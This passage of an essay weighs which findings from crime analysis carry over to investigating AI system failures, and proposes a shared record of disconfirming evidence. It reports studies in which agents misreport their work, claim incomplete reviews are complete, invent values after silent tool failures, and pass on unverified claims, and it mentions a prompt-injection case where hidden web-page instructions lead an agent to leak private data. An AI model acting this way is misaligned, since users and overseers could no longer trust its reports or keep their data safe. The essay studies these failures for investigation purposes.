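A good result with agents might not carry over to people. Anthropic found that its agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, so a record might help them simply as a memory aid. Agents also may not share the reluctance to contradict a partner that kept Goyal and Fussell's students from using their column. Auditors also know they are looking for a planted behaviour, usually a single one, whereas the engineers on Friday don't know whether they have one fault or several.

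## Which findings from crime analysis carry over to AI

The students in the murder task had to name one killer from a fixed set of documents. Engineers investigating an AI failure may be looking for several causes, and they can rerun the system, though it may change before they finish. Some of these differences make a shared record of disconfirming evidence more useful than it was in the laboratory, and others make it less so.

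### One killer, several causes

According to Goyal and Fussell, successful crime investigators pursue several suspects until they can rule out all but one. This works when a murder has one culprit, because each alibi makes the remaining suspects a little more likely to be guilty. But an AI failure often has several causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page and the system's failure to screen what the agent reads are both causes, so proving one doesn't rule out the other.

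The table shows the difference for the three changes to the coding assistant. The middle column applies if exactly one change is to blame and all three are equally likely. The last column applies if each change independently had a one-in-three chance of doing harm and the engineers know only that at least one did.

| What the engineers learn | Chance that the prompt is to blame, if there is one cause | Chance that it is, if there may be several |
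|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 47% |
| The new model did no harm | 50% | 60% |
| The router did harm | 0% | 33% |

When a failure may have several causes, clearing the new model raises suspicion of the prompt less than it would if there were only one cause. The number of possible causes matters more when investigators find a fault in the router. That finding would clear the prompt if there were only one cause, but if there may be several, it only returns the prompt to its original one-in-three chance of being at fault.

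A team that records the evidence against each explanation still can't rely on elimination to find the causes, which weakens the case for a shared record. The evidence is still worth having, but each explanation needs its own test.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 AI agent failures from the Who&When benchmark and thought the official label for the cause was uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans in one session, and each plan could fail for its own reason. In the other five, the blame was hard to divide between agents. For instance, one agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In and colleagues likewise argue that several explanations of one failed run can be right at the same time.

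Companies' published incident reports probably exaggerate the problem, because if a fault has one obvious cause, engineers may fix it within the hour and nobody writes a public postmortem. Assuming a single cause may be good enough for many everyday failures.

### Running the failure again

Engineers can often rerun a failed request with one change undone, which detectives can't do with a crime. This is the best argument against spending much time on a record of disconfirming evidence. If a ten-minute test can show whether restoring the old router fixes the fault, the team doesn't need to write down reasons the new router might not be the cause.

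Tests are often inconclusive, though. Ma and colleagues built a system that guessed which step had caused a failure, edited the plan or an instruction at that point, and ran the agents from there three times. Depending on the set of tasks, it confirmed 15% to 35% of its guesses and refuted 14% to 24%. Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the edited instruction. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. The task failed again, but this wasn't evidence against the guess, because the agent hadn't followed the instruction. An entry in a shared record that said only "tried it, still broken" would have made the failure look like disconfirming evidence.

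A confirmed guess can also be wrong. The system counted a guess as confirmed if two of the three reruns succeeded, regardless of how often the agents would have succeeded without the edit. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, 28% of restarts succeeded with no correction. At that rate, a useless edit would pass the test about one time in five. The rate may well be lower on Ma and colleagues' tasks.

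Reruns of the same task also vary. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by teams of AI agents on web tasks and ran each task three more times from the start. Even at temperature zero, which should make a model's answers repeatable, a rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so for only 41% of the failures. Restoring the recorded run up to the point of failure raised these figures to 81% and 52%. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs, and 39 of them failed at least once in three attempts.

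Most reruns that didn't reproduce the original failure seem to have failed in a different way, since fewer than 7% of the failed tasks succeeded within three attempts. Engineers who record only whether a rerun passed could therefore miss that the original fault had disappeared.

With a rare fault, the number of reruns matters a great deal. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If each rerun has an independent 0.8% chance of showing such a fault, then

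p(no fault in *n* reruns) = (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

If the fault is still there, an engineer who does 100 reruns has a 45% chance of getting only clean answers. It takes 373 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Even that number is optimistic, because it assumes every misrouted request produces a visibly bad answer. If only one in five does, the engineer needs about 1,870 reruns.

The formula also holds only if each rerun has an independent chance of reaching the wrong server. Anthropic's "sticky" routing tended to keep follow-up messages on the same server, so a hundred reruns in one conversation were closer to one trial than to a hundred. The table shows the extreme case, in which a conversation never changes servers.

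| How the engineer sends 100 reruns | Independent trials | Chance that all are clean although the fault exists |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a new conversation | 100 | 45% |
| Ten conversations of ten | 10 | 92% |
| All in one conversation | 1 | 99% |

About one conversation in 125 would show the fault in every answer. Two engineers could each send 100 requests in one conversation and accurately report opposite results, one getting only good answers and the other only bad ones. Sending more requests in the same conversations wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so they would have to start new conversations, or use different accounts if the system keeps each user on one server.

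Reruns vary, which is a reason to keep a shared record. Suppose four engineers each send 100 independent requests and none of them sees the fault. Each has only weak evidence, but if the fault were still there, all 400 reruns would be clean only 4% of the time. The engineers can combine their results only if they have recorded how many requests they sent and how.

### Reading the same logs

The partners in the murder task held different clues, so a shared tool could help them exchange facts. Engineers at one company can often open the same logs and dashboards, so their situation is closer to the condition in *Pitfalls of information access with visualizations in remote collaborative analysis* in which both partners had all the evidence. In that condition, pairs with diagrams persisted with the wrong hypothesis.

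If the comparison holds, AI teams need more protection against early agreement than most of the laboratory pairs did, but a record that mainly passes on facts will help them less. They would benefit more from one that shows which explanations nobody has challenged.

It may not hold completely, because an agent can have access to a log without reading it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw no text from at least one file. Three agents with access to the same logs could therefore have read different parts of them without knowing it. A note of who had read what would then be more useful than the experiment on pairs suggests.

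### A system that changes during the inquiry

An AI company may change a system several times before it understands what went wrong, whereas the facts of a murder stay the same during the investigation, even if memories fade and evidence goes missing. Anthropic released its routing fix on 4 September 2025 but didn't finish installing it on its own platforms and Google's until 16 September, and Amazon's customers waited longer. A complaint from 10 September could therefore have come from a system with or without the fix. The company was also undoing two other faulty changes in those weeks, so a fall in complaints wouldn't have shown which repair had helped most.

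An observation is evidence only about the version that produced it. If the engineers restore Wednesday's model on Friday evening and see the fault again on Saturday, that is some evidence that the new model didn't cause the fault, but only if Saturday's requests went to the restored model.

Coding agents sometimes credit work or a result to the wrong version of the software. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. Of the 339 claims they classified, 12 contained this error. In one case, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version, which was still running.

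Frequent changes make a shared record more valuable, provided that each entry has a time and a version. An undated entry such as "Router ruled out" could do harm, because it might have been correct on Thursday but misleading on Saturday, after somebody had changed the router again.

### The model as a witness

Engineers can ask a model why it did something, much as detectives interview a witness, and they can repeat the question whenever and as often as they like. But a model asked about a session days later usually has no information about it beyond the transcript it is given. Its answer may be an interpretation of that transcript, which a colleague could have provided just as well.

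Engineers can at least check what a model says it did against the trace, and they have good reason to. In Smyth and colleagues' study, agents that had missed a file gave misleading final reports 80% of the time. Most of these reports said the review was complete, and the rest didn't mention that it was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. So an agent that says it found nothing in Tuesday's complaints may not have opened them.

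Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They built a checker from GPT-6 Astra and a list of typical misstatements. The checker compared reports with traces and caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model caught 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find them.

Some false claims begin with a tool that fails without an error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents then asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut this rate roughly tenfold. Without such an instruction, an agent whose log search had silently failed might report that there were no complaints on Tuesday.

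A model's account of why it acted as it did is much harder to check. The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated a net 11% to 37% of prediction errors. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

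Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

Other tests have been less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey describes the evidence for privileged self-knowledge as mixed. It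 also notes that people confidently give reasons for their choices that were not the real causes, so human witnesses have a similar weakness.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic tested whether models can notice changes to their own internal computations. Researchers added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. A "no" from such a witness is weak evidence that nothing changed, even if the model never raises a false alarm, because it misses the change about 80% of the time. Newer models may do better, since these two were the most capable models tested and did best.

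In another experiment, more worrying for investigators, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude accepted the word as intentional. A fault that disturbs a model's internal computations might therefore also change the model's account of what it meant to do.

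In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect internal tampering at all. They asked four openly available models to distinguish internal tampering from a prompt that steered them towards a concept, and the models often confused the two. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The engineers with the broken coding assistant face a similar problem, because a model that can't tell whether its instructions or its internal workings have changed can't tell them whether the prompt or the servers are to blame.

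Singh and colleagues also describe a more positive result from 2025. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately. Models may therefore describe their lasting tendencies better than they explain a particular mistake.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanation can also change from one run to the next, even with the same input. Asking the model several times would show how stable its explanation is, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Investigators can reasonably use an explanation as an idea for a test, but they shouldn't count it for or against a cause until somebody has checked it.

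All this is a reason to note where each entry in the shared record came from. It also makes keeping a record riskier, because a model can fill it with plausible explanations much faster than engineers can check them.

### When the fix works

The murder task ended after a set time, whether or not the pair had found the killer, but an AI investigation is likely to end when a fix appears to work. Stopping then is understandable when users are waiting, but the fix may have removed only one of several causes, or worked around a cause that the team never identified.

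Yang and colleagues describe an application that played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio, and the final report presented this as the established cause. The application later worked when it bypassed a whole group of components, but this didn't show which one was faulty.

A test can even pass while the original fault remains. In one task from Luan and colleagues' study, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They failed because the text they extracted from the web pages didn't include the weather records. On a rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. They still hadn't obtained the records, so they could fail on a similar question.

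Teams are more likely to misjudge a fix when a failure has several causes. Suppose a coding assistant normally gets 10 complaints a day, and a fix brings them down from 75 to 20. The drop would look like a success, although complaints would still be twice the normal level. Fixing the larger fault could also make the smaller one harder to find, because fewer users would report it and fewer engineers would be looking.

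This difference strengthens the case for a shared record of disconfirming evidence. If the record contains "the new model can't explain Tuesday's complaints", that entry stays true even after repairing the model reduces complaints, and it gives the team a reason to keep looking. Police have a similar problem after a conviction, as the case of Kees B showed, but engineers have the advantage of continuing to receive new complaints.

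### What does carry over

**Early commitment has been observed in AI agents but only inferred for human teams.** Anthropic's auditing agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and Riddell and colleagues found that models that anchored on one explanation were more often wrong. The best evidence about people who investigate AI failures is indirect. Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround too soon, but the company's account doesn't show whether they ignored evidence they had. Engineers probably have the same habit, since it has been found in students, doctors and police officers, but nobody has measured how common it is among engineers.

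**Trust in teammates' notes has been observed in AI agents and is inferred for human teams.** *Inaccuracy Blindness in Collaboration Persists, even with an Evaluation Prompt* found that this habit persisted in the murder task even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5, which says the model can pass on claims from its helper agents "without verifying them". In the report on the silent application, for example, the helper's "might" had disappeared by the time the user read it. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use helpers, the agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

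No comparable measurement exists for engineers reading each other's notes about an AI failure. Yang and colleagues chose their cases of admitted errors from those in which a user had objected, so the cases can't show how often people accept an agent's false claims.

**Reluctance to contradict an agreed view is inferred for both crime analysis and AI.** Goyal and Fussell write that analysts often keep ideas to themselves for fear of being wrong, and most of their participants avoided entering evidence against a hypothesis they had settled on with their partner. In the clearest AI case, though, OpenAI's testers did say that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. That is a single case, and people whose job is to criticise a model may find it easier to speak up than an engineer who doubts a colleague's diagnosis.

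AI agents may behave differently from people here. The agents in Yang and colleagues' main collection admitted their mistakes when challenged, but the researchers had selected them for that reason. None of these studies tested whether an agent would contradict a diagnosis that several other agents had already accepted.

Unlike the students, engineers who are reluctant to tell colleagues that they are wrong about the new model can instead send the failing requests to the old model and post the results.

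## What a useful record would contain, and what it would cost

None of the main schemes for reporting AI incidents has a field for explanations that investigators considered and rejected. Air accident investigators do publish such explanations, and one of their reports is a useful model.

### What incident schemes ask for now

Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes of an agent's failure under the system (such as its training or system prompt), the context (such as a malicious web page) and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They list the information that would help an investigator check each group: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools, such as their versions and error messages. The groups and the list help investigators think of several explanations and find evidence about them, but they include no field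 for reporting that a possible cause, such as the system prompt, has been ruled out.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and labels for details such as the agent's level of autonomy and whether anyone was harmed. There is no label for rejected causes, but the registry handles doubt well. Its curators mark a field as unknown if the source doesn't settle it, and they flagged 113 records because the AI's role was debatable. They found real harm in 33% of the events in which they judged that an agent had acted, and calculated that this figure could fall to 27% or rise to 42% depending on how the doubtful cases were settled.

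*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list 17 things that a report on a compromised agent should document. The list sensibly separates what the agent could do by design from what it did, for example the tools it had from the tools it used. The paper also notes that people may hold different accounts of the same incident, but its list does not include rival accounts.

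The EU has one set of incident reporting rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems. For the general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items to report, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The list does not include rejected causes. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

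The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for the "likely causality", the company's preliminary conclusions, its planned investigations and, in the final report, the possible root causes. A company could mention rejected causes in these boxes, but nothing prompts it to. The box for likely causality could also push a company to name a cause while evidence is still coming in, and O'Brien's participants leaned further towards a suspect once they had named him. The box for planned investigations may offset this a little, because it implies that the question is still open.

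### Thirteen factors that did not cause a collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took a year to complete its report. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) begins its analysis with a short account of the accident, then lists 13 factors that "did not contribute to the cause", including the crews' qualifications and health, the condition of both aircraft, and the weather. It gives a reason for each. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the same analysis with numbered findings. The exclusions are findings 1 to 15, and the findings about what went wrong continue from 16, so both have the same standing.

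The entry on staffing is a good example of a useful exclusion. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes that night, and the NTSB rejected a staff shortage as the reason. The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough people were on duty to fill both posts if the supervisor had chosen to. The NTSB kept the related explanation that combining the posts had overloaded the controller.

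Another entry shows why the wording matters. In the list, the NTSB says the controllers and their supervisor were unlikely to have been fatigued, but it later concludes that the supervisor was probably less alert after more than two hours in the role. These findings are compatible because a footnote limits "fatigue" to the effects of too little sleep, long hours awake and a disrupted body clock. Without the footnote, readers could think the NTSB had ruled out any loss of alertness.

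The list comes from a final report, so readers can't tell when the investigators ruled out each factor or whether they had ever favoured it. The list shows that such entries are practical and informative, but not that they stop a team from converging too early. For that, an AI team would have to keep the list while it was still investigating.

### Designing the record

Engineers should share raw observations at once but keep their explanations private for a short time, perhaps 20 minutes, while each writes down how likely each change is to have contributed, and why. Agreement about the cause would then be stronger evidence, because nobody had copied it. The registry's labels lack this independence because a second reviewer checked all 487 records with the existing labels in view. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't report how often the two people agreed. The best evidence for working separately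 comes from Anthropic's auditing agents, which did better when researchers pooled the agents' separate findings.

Before each test, someone should write down what result each explanation predicts. If two explanations predict the same result, the test can't distinguish between them, and the team can skip it. Writing predictions down might have helped the auditors who trained Oak on other tasks notice that narrow sandbagging also predicted no improvement. A written prediction also makes a surprise harder to explain away. Vanik's report, for example, kept its theory about busy servers after a test had produced evidence against it. These cases suggest that written predictions would help, but the cases are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

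Each result needs the number of runs and the size of fault they could have caught. For a fault that comes and goes, a simple rule (with 95% confidence) is

largest fault rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean, independent runs

"No fault in 100 independent runs, so probably under 3%" is therefore a much better entry than "could not reproduce".

The record should label each change "contributes" or "does not contribute", as the NTSB does, rather than "guilty" or "cleared", because several changes can contribute to the same failure. It also needs "undecided" for tests that were too small and "not tested" for explanations nobody has checked. Each label should have a date and a software version.

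Finally, each explanation needs a named person who must look for evidence against it. Goyal and Fussell's experiment suggested that an optional column isn't enough. Assigning this job also makes objections less personal, because colleagues know the person has to raise them. Anyone who finds nothing should record where they looked, since an empty entry could also mean nobody looked.

That person should not be whoever made the change or first blamed it. Under NTSB (2024) guidance, outside organisations help to establish the facts, but only the agency analyses them and decides the cause. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, must by law take part in every air accident investigation. It supplied facts about the Washington collision but had no vote on the findings, several of which criticised it. Similarly, the engineer who wrote the new router should explain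 how it works, and somebody else should decide whether it contributed to the failure.

### The record for the coding assistant

On Friday evening the company restores Wednesday's model for its users. Before anyone opens the record, the four engineers privately write down how likely each change is to have contributed. Three of them put the new model at about 90% and the router below 20%. The fourth, from the infrastructure team, puts the router at 60% and, when the others ask why, explains that it sends some users to a different group of servers.

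On Saturday morning they replay 400 saved sessions on a test system, each as a new conversation. With all three changes in place, the assistant forgets the user's request in 30% of the sessions, compared with about 5% before Monday. They then undo one change at a time and replay the same sessions.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against, and who looked | Prediction if true | Result | Status on Saturday |
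|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's prompt contributes | Deleting one line improves the score on coding tasks | Ana: only some servers show the fault, though all use this prompt, so it is not the only cause | Old prompt: at least 9 points fewer failures | 30% → 18% | Contributes |
| Monday's router contributes | Only some servers show the fault | Ben: read 60 sessions from servers whose traffic did not change, and found no more failures than usual | Old router: at least 9 points fewer failures | 30% → 5% | Contributes |
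| Thursday's model contributes | Complaints rose from 24 on Thursday to 75 on Friday | Carla: Tuesday's traces show the same fault, so it is not the only cause | Old model: fewer failures, but fewer than 9 points may not show | 30% → 28% | Undecided |
| Heavier use explains Friday's surge | None yet | Dan: has not looked yet | About three times as many sessions on Friday as on Thursday | Due Monday | Not tested |

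If the engineers had tested only the prompt, they would have seen failures fall from 30% to 18% and might have closed the incident. Restoring the router returned failures to normal even with the new prompt in place, so the prompt did harm only in combination with the router change.

The team would be most tempted to close the row for the new model, because the drop was only two points. With 400 sessions in each setup, though, the test would often miss a difference smaller than nine points, and the results are compatible with the new model having added as many as eight. Finding a three-point effect reliably would take about 3,600 sessions per setup. The engineers could reasonably restore the old router first and then test whether the new model does any harm with it, since users would get that combination.

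Carla's entry is evidence against the claim that the model caused everything, but not against the claim in her row. An ACH table would have counted the entry against the model and ranked the model lower as a cause. In this record, the entry shows that fixing the model can't be enough, and leaves open whether the model made matters worse.

### Costs and objections

Writing takes attention away from a live incident. Just before the Washington collision, an assistant controller was noting down what the helicopters were doing when the conflict alert sounded. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft and could have done the paperwork later. But the NTSB also could not find out why the tower had combined the two posts earlier that day, because in June 2024 the tower had dropped its rule that staff must document the reason.

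Engineers should therefore limit the damage first and note only what they change and when, which takes seconds. European companies may need these notes anyway. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, draft EU guidance forbids a company to make changes to an AI system during an investigation that could affect later analysis without telling the authorities. The table can wait until users are safe, as long as the team fills it in before announcing a cause. If one quick test has already explained the failure, the team doesn't need a table.

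A record can also become a form that people fill in to satisfy a manager. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the administrative burden of reporting could itself cause failures, and they leave open which of their 17 items should be compulsory. Goyal and Fussell's students mostly used their window to write up conclusions they had already reached. Limiting the record to a few columns and allowing "unknown" as an answer should reduce padding. It would also help if entries had consequences, such as keeping an incident open while a row says "not tested" unless someone signs a reason. Engineers might still write whatever gets the incident closed. If spot checks of the linked traces show that most entries are empty phrases, the company should drop the record.

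Private first entries keep the original investigators from anchoring on each other's views, but they don't help a colleague who joins on Saturday and reads "new model" at the top of the page. The record could show newcomers the observations and test results first, and reveal the explanations after they have written their own. This would take each newcomer some time, and it wouldn't help anyone who had already heard the explanations elsewhere.

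The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. An engineer who writes "we never tested the router on long sessions" may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against their employer. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. In aviation, the U.S. Code partly addresses this by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court struck out a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Participants in an NTSB investigation also certify that they are there to help with safety, not to prepare for litigation.

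That law covers the NTSB's reports, so it would not protect an AI company's own notes. The EU offers less protection. The European Commission's form includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system caused the incident, but this doesn't prevent the form from being used in court. act legal says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. It adds that providers of the most powerful models must keep their incident documents for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest copying the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory, avoid punishing the people who report, and remove their names.

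Until AI companies have similar protection, their engineers can write down observations and tests and leave out remarks about who was careless. The note "Not tested on sessions over an hour" is as useful to the team as a note that also blames someone for the gap. A record may also help in court by showing that the company took other explanations seriously. Some lawyers will still advise against keeping one, and companies may follow that advice when a failure has injured someone.

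Privacy limits what engineers can put in the record, because traces contain users' conversations. The record should hold counts and links rather than copies, so that only people with permission can open the traces. But a link is useless once the company has deleted the trace. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when an investigation needs them, and adding a link to the record could trigger that extension. Traces from customers who have arranged for no storage would still be unavailable.

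Publishing the record could also expose a company's secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could attack a system just to make its owner disclose them in the incident report. They therefore distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose, and suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. But contrary evidence is often too specific to fit a category, as Tuesday's traces were. A company could keep the full record private and publish only the claims and their statuses, with a sentence explaining each. That would be close to the NTSB's list and would give outsiders more information than most AI postmortems do.

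### A trial that could decide the matter

Blind audits are the best place to test the record. AI agents should go first, since researchers can run hundreds of teams of them. Each team would have three agents, a fixed budget and one model to examine. The researchers would assign teams at random to one of three conditions:

- chat and ordinary chronological notes, with no record of explanations
- a shared record that all three agents can see and edit from the start
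- the same record, but with private entries that the team pools a third of the way through

The first group needs notes so that the trial doesn't just measure the record's value as a memory aid. Time spent on the record should come out of the same budget, so that a team that spends more time on it runs fewer tests.

About a third of the models should have nothing planted in them. In the others, the material that agents see first should point to a tempting but wrong explanation, and one agent in each team should have access to evidence against it. At fixed points in every condition, the researchers would privately ask each agent how probable it considers each explanation. They could count a team as having converged prematurely if all three agents were more than 90% sure of one explanation before any of them had used that evidence to test it, even if that explanation was correct.

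The main measure should be the share of teams that reach the right answer, including cases where the right answer is "nothing planted". The researchers should also report the error in the stated probabilities, the number of false accusations, and how often a team dropped the wrong explanation after one agent found the evidence against it.

Suppose 40% of teams without a record get the right answer, and an improvement to 55% would justify the trouble of keeping one. Three conditions require three comparisons, so each needs a stricter significance threshold than usual (p < 0.017). If each team's result were independent, about 230 teams per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. But the record will probably help more with some models than with others. If its benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a better plan is to use 100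 models and assign three teams per condition to each. This plan requires 900 audits and 2,700 agent runs, less than a quarter of the number Sheshadri and colleagues needed to compare their 13 sets of tools.

Comparing the two kinds of record with each other matters as much as comparing them with ordinary notes. If pooled entries beat ordinary notes but a record shared from the start does not, early sharing is probably the problem. If neither record helps, the extra columns aren't worth the time they take from testing.

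Researchers should then test the more successful record with human teams, because agents may not share people's reluctance to contradict a colleague. Detecting a rise from 40% to 65% would take about 60 teams of three with the record and 60 with ordinary notes. Few companies could spare 360 engineers, so most participants would have to be students working on audits that take an afternoon.

A large company could also run a version of the trial on its own incidents by requiring the record for a random half and comparing how many incidents in each half it has to reopen within a month. It would need about 900 incidents in each half to detect a fall in the share reopened from 20% to 15%. OpenAI's agents have already handled roughly that many slowdowns in ChatGPT.
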